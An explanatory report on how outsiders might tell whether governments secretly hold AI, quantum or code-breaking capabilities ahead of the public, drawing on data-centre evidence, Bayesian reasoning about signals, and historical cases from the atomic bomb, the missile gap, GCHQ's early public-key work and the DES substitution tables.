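# Whether governments secretly hold more advanced AI or quantum computers, and how outsiders can tell

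## What it means for a government to be ahead, and what counts as evidence

Some people believe that governments secretly hold artificial intelligence (AI) models, quantum computers or code-breaking methods well ahead of anything public. They most often suspect the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and also approves the encryption used to protect the US government's classified systems. Governments have run very large technical projects in secret before, including the atomic bomb, so the belief is not absurd. Outsiders cannot inspect a classified programme, so they have to reason from buildings, budgets, career moves, official announcements and the occasional leak.

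In online debates the question usually takes the form "does the US government have smarter models than the companies?" People who ask it may have any of four claims in mind:

- A government agency has built a better system than any company has.
- An agency gets to use a company's model before the public can.
- An agency has a version of a company's model with fewer restrictions.
- An agency knows a result, such as a way to break a cipher, that others do not know.

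Each can be true while the others are false, and the public record already gives substantial evidence that the US government has early access and looser restrictions. The AI company Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from public use over safety concerns, and by May 2026 the White House was preparing to act as gatekeeper for the most powerful new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). That role would let the government see models before the public does. TechRadar reported that Anthropic has also made models called Claude Gov for US national security agencies, modified to "refuse less" when handling classified material. Companies train their public models to refuse some requests, and a version that refuses fewer can be much more useful to an intelligence analyst without being any smarter.

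Rumours of secret government AI could easily start when a government runs a company's model on a classified network. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Anthropic's Claude was for a time among the only large language models the US Defense Department had approved for its classified networks. Claude got there through a 2024 deal with Palantir, which ran the secure software, and Amazon Web Services, which ran the cloud. A true report that a classified network runs a powerful AI therefore doesn't show that the government built it.

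Whether a government is ahead also depends on whom it is compared with. AI companies use unreleased models that outsiders know little about, so an agency could have something better than any public product and still be behind what the companies use internally. Fortune (2026) reported in August that critics saw this internal use as a gap in many earlier proposals for governing AI. For ciphers, the natural comparison is with published research, and the useful measure is lead time, which is how long a capability exists in secret before others publish it or reach it independently.

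### What it takes to train a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. To make one, a company starts with a program that contains a vast number of adjustable numerical values. It runs text, code and other data through the program in batches, adjusting the values slightly after each batch to improve the program's predictions. It then trains the model further on tasks and feedback. The arithmetic is simple, but there is so much of it that it has to run in parallel on many thousands of specialised chips, which need buildings, cooling and electricity.

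The Anthropic-Amazon data centre at New Carlisle is the largest site in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), a ranking by the research group Epoch AI. Its computing hardware can draw about 1,037 megawatts, more than the roughly 800 that the city of San Diego draws on average. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes capital costs of $38 billion per gigawatt, including $26 billion for servers and networks. At that rate, New Carlisle would cost about $39 billion, although a site this size can serve many purposes besides training a single model.

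The final training run, which produces the finished model, is a small part of the cost of developing it. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, only about a tenth of it on the final runs of released models. Most of the rest went on experiments, synthetic training data and models that were never released. A latecomer might save money on experiments by copying methods that already work, which would make final runs a larger share of its spending. Denain and Wu looked for this pattern in two smaller Chinese companies, found that final runs took 23% and 12% of R&D compute spending, and called the evidence inconclusive.

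A secret project would also need specialists. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) put research staff, including their company shares, at 29 to 49% of the full cost of the models it examined in depth, and energy at only 2 to 6%. The project would have to hire these people away from employers who pay in shares, and their former colleagues would probably notice that they had left.

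### What encryption protects, and what could break it

Code-breaking can leave far fewer traces. Two people who share a secret key can use it to encrypt their messages. Strangers on the internet have no shared key, so they rely on public-key cryptography, which uses a public key that anyone may know and a private key that stays with its owner. A browser uses it to agree on a secret key with a bank's website and to check that the site belongs to the bank. Digital signatures use the same kind of key pair to let a phone check that a software update comes from its maker. Anyone who could work out private keys from public ones could impersonate the bank, forge the update and read a great deal of encrypted traffic.

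Public-key cryptography relies on calculations that are easy to do but hard to reverse. In RSA, one of the two oldest widely used methods, the key's owner multiplies two large prime numbers and publishes the product. Multiplying 101 by 103 is quick, but finding the two primes from 10,403 takes longer. For a number of about 600 digits, a common size, no published method can find them on an ordinary computer in any useful time. Diffie-Hellman, the other old method, relies on the difficulty of discrete logarithms, in which an attacker sees the start and result of a repeated operation and has to find the number of repetitions. Elliptic-curve cryptography uses a version of the same problem that allows much shorter keys.

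Cryptographers measure how hard a method is to break in "bits of security". A method has 128 bits of security if the best known attack needs about 2<sup>128</sup> steps, a number with 39 digits, and every further bit doubles the work. Keys must be longer than this number of bits for some methods. For 128 bits of security, an RSA key must be 3,072 bits long and an elliptic-curve key 256, according to *Cryptographic Key Length Recommendation*, a website that tabulates official guidance. The elliptic-curve key needs twice as many bits as the security level because the best public attack on a good 256-bit curve takes roughly the square root of 2<sup>256</sup> steps, which is 2<sup>128</sup>. RSA needs even longer keys because mathematicians have found much better shortcuts for factoring.

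These ratings are based only on publicly known attacks. If an agency had found a better one, the true figure would be lower, but the published table would not change. Such a mathematical result may fit in a few pages and not require a large power supply, although using it against real traffic might still take a lot of computing.

A large quantum computer would be another way to break public-key encryption. It would use a method that the mathematician Peter Shor found in the 1990s, which factors a number by looking for a repeating pattern. To factor 15, for example, one can start with the powers of 7, which are 7, 49, 343, 2,401 and so on. Divided by 15, they leave the remainders 7, 4, 13 and 1, and then the series repeats, so its period is 4. Raising 7 to half the period gives 49, and the numbers on either side of 49 reveal the factors, because 48 shares the factor 3 with 15 and 50 shares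 the factor 5. (Some starting numbers fail, and one then tries another.) For a 600-digit number, finding the period by stepping through the powers would take hopelessly long. A quantum computer can work on a huge range of powers together and make them interfere like waves, so that a reading is likely to reveal the period. *What Is Post-Quantum Cryptography?*, a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), misleadingly describes the machine as sifting through all the possible prime factors at once. A machine that merely held every candidate would return a random one when read. A variant of Shor's method finds discrete logarithms, so a quantum computer could break Diffie-Hellman and elliptic-curve cryptography as well as RSA.

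Quantum computers hold information in qubits, which are fragile, so engineers combine many physical qubits into one logical qubit that is reliable enough for a long computation. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush et al., 2026) estimates that 1,200 logical qubits, made from fewer than 500,000 physical ones, could break a 256-bit elliptic curve. Publicly known devices have at most a few thousand physical qubits, according to *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026).

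Post-quantum cryptography is the planned replacement for methods that a quantum computer could break. It runs on ordinary computers and relies on problems that nobody has published a fast way to solve, even with a quantum computer. The US standards include ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures. Governments have good reason to press for the change before any code-breaking quantum computer exists. NIST estimates that getting a new algorithm into real systems can take 10 to 20 years, and an adversary can record encrypted traffic today to try to read it later. Official urgency is therefore weak evidence of a secret machine, because we would expect it whether or not such a machine existed.

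### Kinds of signal

In this report, a signal is a publicly observable fact that is more or less likely if a hidden capability exists than if it does not.

| Signal | What outsiders can observe | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Physical footprint | Buildings, cooling units, generators, power lines | That a computing site exists and roughly how large it is |
| Money | Budgets, contracts, company accounts | Whether anyone has paid for a project of the necessary size |
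| People | Job adverts, specialists who move or drop out of sight | Where scarce expertise is collecting |
| Publications that stop | Researchers or whole topics going quiet | That somebody now considers the subject sensitive |
| Official behaviour | Approved algorithms, warnings, purchasing rules | What officials fear or plan for, possibly on secret grounds |
| Prices | Chips, electricity, assets that a cipher protects | Demand from an unseen buyer, or somebody exploiting a secret |
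| Leaks | Documents, whistleblowers | The capability itself, if the leak is genuine and specific |

Physical evidence is the easiest to check. Epoch AI recognises an AI data centre in satellite images by its cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and electrical substation, and then looks for permits. Diesel generators pollute the air, so an operator normally needs an air-quality permit, and the application often lists the number and power of the generators. But even a perfect analysis of a site may not show who rents the chips inside, and the customer could be a government even if the building has a company's name on it.

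When a project's buildings are hidden, it may be better to start by looking for its people. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, a 2026 paper on how to police limits on AI development, proposes that intelligence agencies first look for the people and organisations likely to do restricted work. According to the paper, monitoring public research would probably help mainly against rule-breakers who are not hiding.

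A signal can also be real but bear on none of the four claims. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) ran a detector of AI-written text over public documents from US and Chinese government sources. The average share of text it flagged rose from near zero in 2021 to about 5% for the US sources and 7% for the Chinese ones by 2026. Officials in both countries are evidently using language models, but a civil servant using an ordinary commercial chatbot could leave the same traces as one using a secret system.

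### How much a signal should move an estimate

Before looking at any signal, one needs a base rate, which is how often something of this kind has been true in comparable past cases. That rate depends heavily on which cases one considers comparable. A code-breaking agency keeping a mathematical discovery secret is a different sort of event from a government secretly outbuilding an entire industry, so each of the four claims needs its own base rate. The record is also incomplete, since it contains only the secrets that eventually came out.

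The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the signal is if the capability exists than if it does not. Suppose the base rate gives odds of 1 to 20, a probability of just under 5%, and a signal appears that is four times as likely if the capability exists. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives 4 to 20, or 1 to 5, a probability of about 17%.

Suppose a government has a hidden capability in 10 of 210 situations, and a signal appears in 80% of those 10 and in 20% of the other 200. The signal then appears 8 times when the capability exists and 40 times when it doesn't. An observer who sees the signal is right to be more suspicious than before, but would be wrong five times out of six to conclude that the capability exists.

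The same arithmetic applies when outsiders find nothing. Suppose the odds that a government has a secret gigawatt data centre are 1 to 20, outsiders would notice it nine times out of ten, and false alarms are rare enough to ignore. Finding nothing then multiplies the odds by about 0.1, which lowers them to 1 to 200. If outsiders would learn of a secret attack on a cipher only one time in ten, finding nothing multiplies the same starting odds by about 0.9, which lowers them only to about 1 to 22. The percentages are invented, but the same reasoning makes "we would have heard about it" a decent argument against a claim only if outsiders would probably have noticed were it true.

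Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range from 30 to 79%, so a site's absence from it proves little by itself. Very large sites are more likely to be noticed than that average suggests, and many of the sites that escape notice are probably below 100 megawatts. A smaller site's power supply might not reveal it either. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a 2025 survey of detection methods, estimates that 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts and notes that some naval reactors can supply that much. The 130 megawatts is about an eighth of New Carlisle's capacity.

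Concealment lowers the chance of detection further. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), a paper on insider threats, argues that organisations tend to underestimate how many spies they have because they treat having caught none as a sign that there are none.

Several signals together can build a strong case, but only if each adds something new. On December 2, 2026, the NSA and two other US bodies warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption in use. Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, and Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, both covered the official announcements. Suppose such an announcement should multiply a reader's odds by four. A reader who started at 1:20 and counted each article separately would reach 16:20, a probability of 44%, when the announcement itself justified only 17%. When two signals partly overlap,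 the second should count only for what it adds once the first is known.

Epoch AI's work on OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, comes closer to real corroboration. It gives six estimates of each building's power capacity, some based on direct reports and others on the cooling equipment or the chips. All six fall between 139 and 190 megawatts. A mistake in counting fans would not affect a count of chips. But the estimates are not fully independent, because Epoch AI tuned its cooling model against reference figures, some of which came from chip counts.

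## Nuclear weapons and missiles: what outsiders inferred, rightly and wrongly

Between 1940 and 1961 the United States and the Soviet Union hid several large weapons programmes from each other and from their own citizens. Declassified files now make it possible to check outsiders' guesses. A Soviet physicist and an American economist reached correct conclusions from open sources. US intelligence analysts, who also had spies and intercepted letters, misjudged the date of the first Soviet atomic bomb by almost four years and later greatly overestimated the Soviet missile force.

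### The physics papers that stopped

In early 1939 physicists learned that a neutron, one of the particles in an atom's core, can split a uranium atom. If each split released more neutrons, those could split further atoms in a chain reaction, and a fast enough reaction would be a bomb. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard wanted his colleagues to stop publishing on the subject before Nazi Germany could learn from them. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* reconstructs the early failure of this effort from letters and interviews. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered Szilard's proposal with "Nuts!" By March the Columbia physicists had found the extra neutrons and reluctantly agreed to delay their papers. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris had found them too but refused to wait, partly because a misleading American news release led them to think a team in Washington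 had already announced the result. In April they published an estimate of how many neutrons each split releases, which prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments.

Scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission after war broke out in September 1939. In the still-neutral United States, papers kept appearing until mid-1940, though Szilard persuaded several authors to hold back their work. Fermi, under protest, withheld a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. Louis Turner of Princeton held back a paper predicting the bomb material now called plutonium. In June 1940 two Berkeley physicists, who had not seen the connection with bombs, published a closely related result, and scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a member of a National Academy of Sciences committee,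 then asked journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. Within a few weeks his group was stopping every sensitive paper in the country, without any government involvement.

Georgy Flerov had reason to check those journals for replies to his own work. In 1940 he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium atoms occasionally split without being hit by a neutron, a finding that would normally have drawn responses from abroad. After Germany invaded the Soviet Union, he became an air force lieutenant and tried to keep up with uranium research in his spare time. According to an encyclopedia entry, *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*, he noticed that the foreign articles had disappeared and concluded that other countries had made the work secret because they were building a bomb. In 1941 and 1942 he wrote to his former chief Igor Kurchatov, to the official in charge of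 wartime science and to Stalin. *Georgy Flerov*, a profile from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, quotes his warning that once the West had a bomb "there will be no time to decide who was guilty". It is unclear whether Stalin saw the letter.

The war was affecting all of science, so thinner journals alone would not have supported Flerov's conclusion. TIME reported a "voluntary censorship" of US scientific publications and noted that the *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one. But groups in several countries had been racing to publish on fission, sometimes within days of each other. Questions remained, yet the leading researchers all stopped writing about it, which is much more likely if somebody was holding the papers back than if everyone had lost interest. Ptak, a bookseller who writes about the history of science, cites Kurchatov's colleague Igor Golovin,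 who recalled that the lack of any American response to the 1940 discovery also helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were developing a bomb.

Flerov was right partly because of his timing. The American silence began before there was a serious bomb project to hide. In the spring of 1940 the US government's uranium committee was almost inactive. Britain decided to build a bomb only in the late summer of 1941, and President Roosevelt told his advisers to pursue the idea that October. A reader who used Flerov's reasoning in the autumn of 1940 would have inferred a government project about a year too early. The missing papers showed only that physicists thought the subject dangerous. Anyone watching for quantum-computing researchers to stop publishing would face the same ambiguity. The halt revealed that something was going on, but it protected the details. German scientists wrongly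 concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to a scarce form of hydrogen that they never got enough of.

Moscow already had much better evidence than Flerov's. *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), which the historian recorded for the same museum, describes how a Soviet agent in London passed on a British report concluding that 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium would make a bomb. The report reached Moscow in October 1941. Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the intelligence services, suspected a trap, and the German army was advancing on the city, so nobody acted. Stalin ordered a modest project in September 1942 and made it a crash programme only after Hiroshima.

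### The price of lithium

A hydrogen bomb gets energy from fusing light atoms. The first American device, tested in November 1952, used liquid deuterium, which engineers had to keep extremely cold. A solid compound of lithium and deuterium would allow a bomb small enough for an aircraft to carry, and in June 1951 the US Atomic Energy Commission had secretly agreed to start producing the compound. The first American test of a bomb with this fuel, Castle Bravo, took place in the Marshall Islands on March 1, 1954.

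Armen Alchian was an economist at RAND, a research institute that worked for the US military. He knew the engineers there were keeping one bomb ingredient secret, and that the candidates included lithium, beryllium, thorium and thallium. When he asked a colleague, Herman Kahn, which it was, Kahn said "Can't tell you". Alchian looked up in a government yearbook which companies produced each metal, then followed their share prices. Only the Lithium Corporation of America's shares rose sharply. He circulated a memorandum called "The Stock Market Speaks", but RAND told him to withdraw it two days later, and no copy survives.

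Newhard (2014), in *The stock market speaks*, redid the analysis as an event study, which compares a share's price movements around an event with those of similar shares and the wider market. He collected daily prices for 1953 and 1954 from the *Wall Street Journal*. He kept one producer for each candidate metal and left out large, diversified companies such as DuPont, because one metal would hardly have affected their share price.

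| Company | Candidate metal | Return in March 1954 | Return in all of 1954 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithium Corporation of America | Lithium | 28% | 461% |
| Beryllium Corporation | Beryllium | −5% | 64% |
| American Smelting and Refining | Thallium | 15% | 61% |
| Metal Hydrides | Thorium | 20% | 62% |
| Dow Jones Industrial Average | None | 2–3% | 43% |

Most of this enormous gap opened after Alchian says he wrote. He recalled writing in January, before the test, after the share had risen from $2 or $3 in August to about $13 in December. In Newhard's data, the share hit a low of $3.50 in mid-September, ended the year at $5.125, and did not reach $13 until March 23, three weeks after the test. If Alchian did write in January, he had seen a rise of roughly 50% from the September low, in a share that ended 1953 slightly below where it began the year.

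Struby (2024), in *Explosive returns*, tested whether that smaller rise was meaningful. He took the average return from January to July 1953 as normal and added up everything above it from August onwards. By this measure the Lithium Corporation's gains were statistically significant for most of the time between mid-November and mid-December. The result is rather fragile. Ending the baseline period one month earlier pushes it below the usual threshold, and including prices from later in 1954 in the baseline makes it mostly disappear until the end of March. There is also a dull rival explanation. On November 30 the company reported profits of 26 cents a share for nine months, up from 3 cents a year before, and investors who expected good results could have bought the shares without a thought for bombs. (Government orders may have been behind some of those profits, in which case both explanations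 are partly true.)

Lithium was not much of a secret by then either. *Popular Science* had speculated in 1952 that it might be used in hydrogen bombs. On January 28, 1954, a month before the test, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that lithium was the key to a new top-secret hydrogen bomb that was simpler, cheaper and easier to transport, and it named the Lithium Corporation as one of three producers. Newhard argues that almost nobody outside a small circle knew what Castle Bravo would test, and that private information was leaking into the share price. Some of it may have been, but people who bought the shares in February could have been acting on the newspaper report alone.

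Moderate evidence was enough for Alchian to get the right answer because he already knew that there was a secret ingredient and had a list of four candidates. If each started with a one in four chance, a price rise three times as likely for the true ingredient as for another metal would have raised his confidence to 50%. The order to withdraw the memorandum may have been better evidence than the prices, since RAND would have had less reason to suppress a wrong guess.

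### The Soviet atomic bomb

The analysts who tried to date the first Soviet bomb had far more information. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005), a study by a CIA historian, traces their forecasts. In October 1946 the Office of Reports and Estimates, soon to be part of the new CIA, expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953. In December 1947 it thought one before 1953 doubtful. By July 1948 it considered mid-1953 the most probable date and mid-1950 the earliest date even "remotely possible", in the words of the memorandum reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*. CIA analysts repeated both dates on August 24, 1949, five days before the Soviet Union tested its bomb. Other predictions were further off. Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, predicted 20 years, and President Truman thought the Soviets would never build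 one, according to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*.

In early September 1949, a US Air Force weather plane flying between Japan and Alaska collected radioactive particles on its filters, and chemists worked out that they came from an atomic explosion, the first Soviet test. *JOE-1* (2009) explains that Moscow did not know the Americans had a system for detecting tests, so Truman's public announcement on September 23 probably stunned Stalin. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, notes that the CIA's estimators were so cut off from scientific intelligence that three days before the announcement they issued another paper giving mid-1953 as the probable date of the first Soviet bomb.

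They had hoped to follow Soviet progress through published physics. But Soviet physicists had stopped discussing the subject openly when the Second World War began, and by March 1948, according to the CIA's field reports, no useful science of any kind was coming out. Flerov had noticed the same kind of silence, but it didn't help them estimate a date.

The analysts therefore based their estimates on the Soviet uranium supply. The United States and Britain controlled nearly all known high-grade ore, while Soviet ore often contained only 1 or 2% uranium. Western governments also restricted exports of equipment for processing it. The analysts used pre-war geological surveys to work out how much uranium the Soviets could have, and concluded that a shortage would delay them for years. They then assumed that Soviet scientists would take about as long over each step as the Americans had.

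Calcium shipments were good evidence against this. Very pure calcium can be used to extract uranium metal from ore. In January 1947 a source inside a chemical plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of such calcium a month, when the whole United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Shipping papers later showed three rail cars of it going to Elektrostal, near Moscow, where German specialists were producing uranium for the Soviets. The CIA tested samples and found them suitable, and wartime aerial photographs of the plant supported the production figures. Thirty tons of calcium a month could yield up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month.

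An intelligence report of June 1947 acknowledged that the calcium seemed to imply two large reactors for making plutonium, but dismissed the idea because a project of that size "cannot be supported by the estimated reserves of uranium ore". The reserve estimate was weaker evidence than the calcium, because it came from old surveys of a country that had barely looked for uranium, while the calcium was actually being shipped by train.

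The uranium shortage had been real. Holloway says that in August 1945 the Soviet government did not know where its uranium would come from. In 1946 it found large deposits in the part of Germany it occupied, and it put huge numbers of people to work on them. By 1951 the project involved more than 600,000 people, about 200,000 of them mining uranium in Eastern Europe. Soviet scientists also had designs stolen from the Americans and knew that a bomb would work, so the American timetable was a poor guide to theirs. The CIA's analysts still believed in 1950 that spying on the American project had not helped the Soviets at all.

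Steury gives several reasons why the analysts neglected the calcium. One CIA scientist of the time blamed hubris. Many of the analysts were physicists and engineers, and may have trusted geology more than an informant. The office was also busy with other work, and none of the roughly 80 estimates it wrote between 1946 and 1949 was specifically about the Soviet bomb.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a warhead to the United States. The first Sputnik satellites followed within weeks. US analysts then judged in a special estimate that the Soviets were giving the missile extremely high priority and might already be running a crash programme. A CIA (1975) history dates the "missile gap" controversy from this estimate. The analysts could observe test flights but knew little about how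 many missiles the Soviets were making or where they were putting them, so they estimated what Soviet factories could produce and how many missiles Soviet planners would want. These estimates suggested that the Soviet Union would soon be far ahead.

| When US analysts made the estimate | Soviet ICBM launchers in mid-1961 |
|---|---|
| Early 1960 | 140–200 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 |
| September 21, 1961 | 10–25 |
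| Figure usually given in later histories | About 4 |

Some people in the intelligence agencies had doubts early on. In February 1960 a group from the armed services, the CIA and the NSA began reviewing the evidence for launch sites, and in April it reported that the test range at Tyuratam was the only operational one. The official estimate then was that 35 missiles would be on launchers by that summer. After the CIA's director heard the findings, the agencies responded by setting up a permanent group to search more thoroughly. The next estimate, printed in the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate*, described three possible Soviet programmes. Under the largest, the Soviets could have badly damaged most US bomber bases in an opening salvo by mid-1961.

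In April 1960, it was reasonable, up to a point, to maintain that the Soviets might have missile launchers no one had seen, because U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the Soviet Union. The flights over the country stopped in May, when the Soviets shot down a U-2.

The Corona satellites changed that. They dropped their film to Earth in capsules, which aircraft caught in mid-air. The first successful mission, in August 1960, photographed more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together. Soviet ICBMs of the time needed large, conspicuous launch pads, so once satellites had photographed most of the likely areas, not finding any was strong evidence that few existed. Searches for data centres in satellite images depend on the same principle. According to the Military Wiki, the new defense secretary, Robert McNamara, went through Corona photographs himself in January 1961 and found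 no launchers.

Even so, the estimate came down slowly. The CIA, the State Department and the armed services contributed to the June figure, which appeared in the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). In another paper that month, the CIA (1961) still listed its evidence on deployment under headings such as "Suitable Regions" and "Suspected Areas". More satellite film arrived over the summer, along with documents from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer spying for the West, that described trouble with the missiles. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, this material had little immediate effect because it clashed so badly with what people expected and they were not yet sure of Penkovsky. A September memorandum published by the State Department described 50 to 100 launchers as "probably too high" and recorded views within the agencies ranging from "a few"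 to 125.

The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) reproduces the revised estimate of September 21. Analysts attributed the sharp cut in ICBM numbers to new information, which they said also supported their existing figures for medium-range missiles. A later estimate in the State Department's records put 105 to 120 ICBM launchers in operation by October 1963, at sites begun before December 1961. The Soviets did build an ICBM force of roughly the size that analysts had predicted, but about two years later than they had expected.

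Corona was itself an example of a government well ahead of the public. The Air Force described the launches as a scientific programme called Discoverer, and the government kept the photographs secret until President Clinton declassified them in February 1995. The first cameras could pick out objects about 12 metres across. Civilian customers could not buy satellite pictures that sharp until the French SPOT satellite went up in 1986, which gave the government a lead of about 25 years. Revealing the secret would have reassured people. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960, and voters could not know that the government had already taken the first photographs that would help to disprove it.

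### Why some of these inferences held up

Flerov and Alchian could answer their questions with crude signals. Flerov wanted to know whether a project existed, and Alchian wanted to know which of four metals was in a bomb he already knew about. The intelligence analysts had to estimate the date of the first Soviet bomb and the number of Soviet missiles. Both depended on decisions, discoveries and breakdowns inside the Soviet Union that the analysts could not see, so they filled the gaps with assumptions about Soviet capabilities. They underestimated the Soviets' ability to build a bomb because they underestimated the supply of ore. They may have been roughly right about how many missiles Soviet industry could build, but the Soviets had not yet built that many. Because the errors ran in opposite directions, this record does not support a general rule that rivals are always further ahead than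 they look, or always further behind.

The analysts also had evidence that pointed to the right answer. They were more at fault over the calcium than over the launch sites, because tons of a material with no other plausible use are hard to explain away. The search for launch sites was still far from complete in April 1960. By the summer of 1961 Corona had covered much more of the country, which made the June estimate harder to defend.

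The successes of Flerov and Alchian are also somewhat weaker evidence than they seem, because people still tell these stories only because both men turned out to be right. Other physicists must have seen a topic go quiet for ordinary reasons, and other economists have surely read a secret into a share price that rose by chance. Nobody has collected those cases, so we can't tell how often this kind of reasoning works.

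## Code-breaking knowledge that agencies held before the public

Intelligence agencies have several times known something about ciphers years before it was published, and in a few cases records show both when they knew it and when it became public. The longest documented lead was about 16 years, for differential cryptanalysis, a method of attacking ciphers. The other leads were much shorter, and outsiders sometimes matched or were ahead of the agencies. Because this work needed no factories or test sites, almost the only evidence outsiders had at the time was odd features in the standards that agencies had helped write.

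### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

In the 1960s Britain's armed forces struggled to manage the huge quantities of secret keys that their communications needed. James Ellis worked at GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, and like everyone else he thought it obvious that two people could not communicate securely without first sharing a secret. Ellis says in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that a 1944 report from Bell Telephone changed his mind. It proposed that the receiver of a phone call should add noise to the line and then subtract it, so that an eavesdropper would hear only the noise. The callers needed no shared secret because the receiver took part in the encryption.

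In January 1970 Ellis proved that the same thing was possible for ordinary encrypted messages, using three enormous imaginary tables. The recipient looks up a secret number in the first table and openly sends the result to the sender. The sender looks up that result and the message together in the second table, and sends back the entry. The recipient then uses the secret number and the third table to recover the message. If the tables were large and random enough, even an eavesdropper with copies of all three couldn't work backwards, but nobody could build such tables.

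Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, within six weeks of joining GCHQ. He says in Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks* that he laid the groundwork overnight, unaware of how many colleagues had already tried and failed. *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (Cocks, 1973) has the receiver pick two primes and send their product to the sender. With tiny numbers, the primes might be 5 and 7 and their product 35. To send the message 2, the sender raises it to the 35th power and divides by 35, which leaves a remainder of 18. The receiver uses the primes to work out two small exponents, 5 and 3. Dividing 18<sup>5</sup> by 7 leaves a remainder of 2, and so does dividing 18<sup>3</sup> by 5, so the message must be 2. An eavesdropper would have to factor the product to find those exponents. RSA is essentially the same method, except that it allows a free choice of the power that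 the sender uses.

Two months later Malcolm Williamson, a childhood friend of Cocks who also worked at GCHQ, produced another scheme, which he described in *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* (1974). The sender encrypts the message, the recipient encrypts it again, the sender removes the first layer and the recipient removes the second, so the message crosses the line three times. Williamson later thought of a simpler method, now known as the Diffie-Hellman key exchange. Two people start from the same public number, each raises it to a secret power, and they swap the results. Each then raises the number they received to their own secret power, and both get the same number, which they can use as a key.

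Williamson did not write this up until August 10, 1976. In *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption* (Williamson, 1976), he explains that he had "come to doubt the whole theory" because he could not prove his earlier method secure. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman had already presented the idea of public-key cryptography at a conference that June, and they published the key exchange in November. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman described RSA in a memorandum dated April 4, 1977.

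GCHQ was therefore almost six and a half years ahead on the general idea and more than three years ahead on RSA. Its documented lead on the key exchange was only three months, but Ellis says that Williamson had the idea long before he wrote it down. The idea came after the January 1974 paper, so the actual lead was at most two years and ten months.

GCHQ gained very little from any of this. It shared the idea with allied agencies but decided that using it would cost too much. Williamson guessed that a minicomputer would need about five minutes to produce 1,600 bits of key. Cocks learned from *Scientific American* that outsiders had rediscovered his method. Public researchers also found things GCHQ had not. Ellis concedes that nobody inside had anticipated a family of schemes based on the "knapsack problem", although these turned out to be weak. The US Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie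 Cryptologic Iconoclast* credits Diffie with introducing digital signatures, which Ellis does not claim for GCHQ in his history.

GCHQ announced all this in December 1997. Its claim to priority invites some suspicion because it came 20 years late and the papers GCHQ released were retyped copies. GCHQ has since published scans of some originals. A contributor to Cryptography Stack Exchange compared the scans of Ellis's 1970 paper and Cocks's 1973 note with the retyped versions and found only small differences. Diffie accepted GCHQ's account, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*. Bobby Inman, a former NSA director, has claimed that the NSA discovered public-key cryptography even earlier, but nobody has substantiated that.

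### The substitution tables in DES

The Data Encryption Standard (DES) was the first encryption method that the US government approved for commercial use. The National Bureau of Standards (NBS), now NIST, asked companies for designs in May 1973 and again in August 1974, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee. IBM submitted one, the NSA gave technical advice, and NBS adopted the result in 1977. DES encrypts 64 bits at a time with a 56-bit key, in 16 rounds. Each round mixes part of the key into half of those 64 bits and passes the result through eight substitution tables, or S-boxes, which each turn six bits into four.

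NBS published the tables, called S-boxes, but not the reasons for choosing them. According to NBS, mathematicians at a workshop in the 1970s discussed the S-boxes' "non-random structure", and some participants thought the key was too short. Many people suspected that the S-boxes hid a trap door that would let the NSA read encrypted messages.

The tables did have a hidden purpose, which was to resist differential cryptanalysis. The attack works in four steps:

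1. The attacker gets the target machine to encrypt two messages that differ in a few chosen bits.
2. The machine mixes the same key bits into both, which leaves the difference between them unchanged. If the messages are 1011 and 0010 and the key is 0110, mixing in the key gives 1101 and 0100. Both before and after, the two differ in the first and last bits.
3. The S-boxes do change the difference, but unevenly. In the first S-box, for example, 32 pairs of inputs differ in the pattern 110100. An even spread over the 16 possible output differences would give each of them two pairs, but one of them gets eight.
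4. The attacker predicts the likeliest path of differences through the rounds. When two encrypted messages differ as predicted, they have probably followed that path, and the attacker can deduce some of the key.

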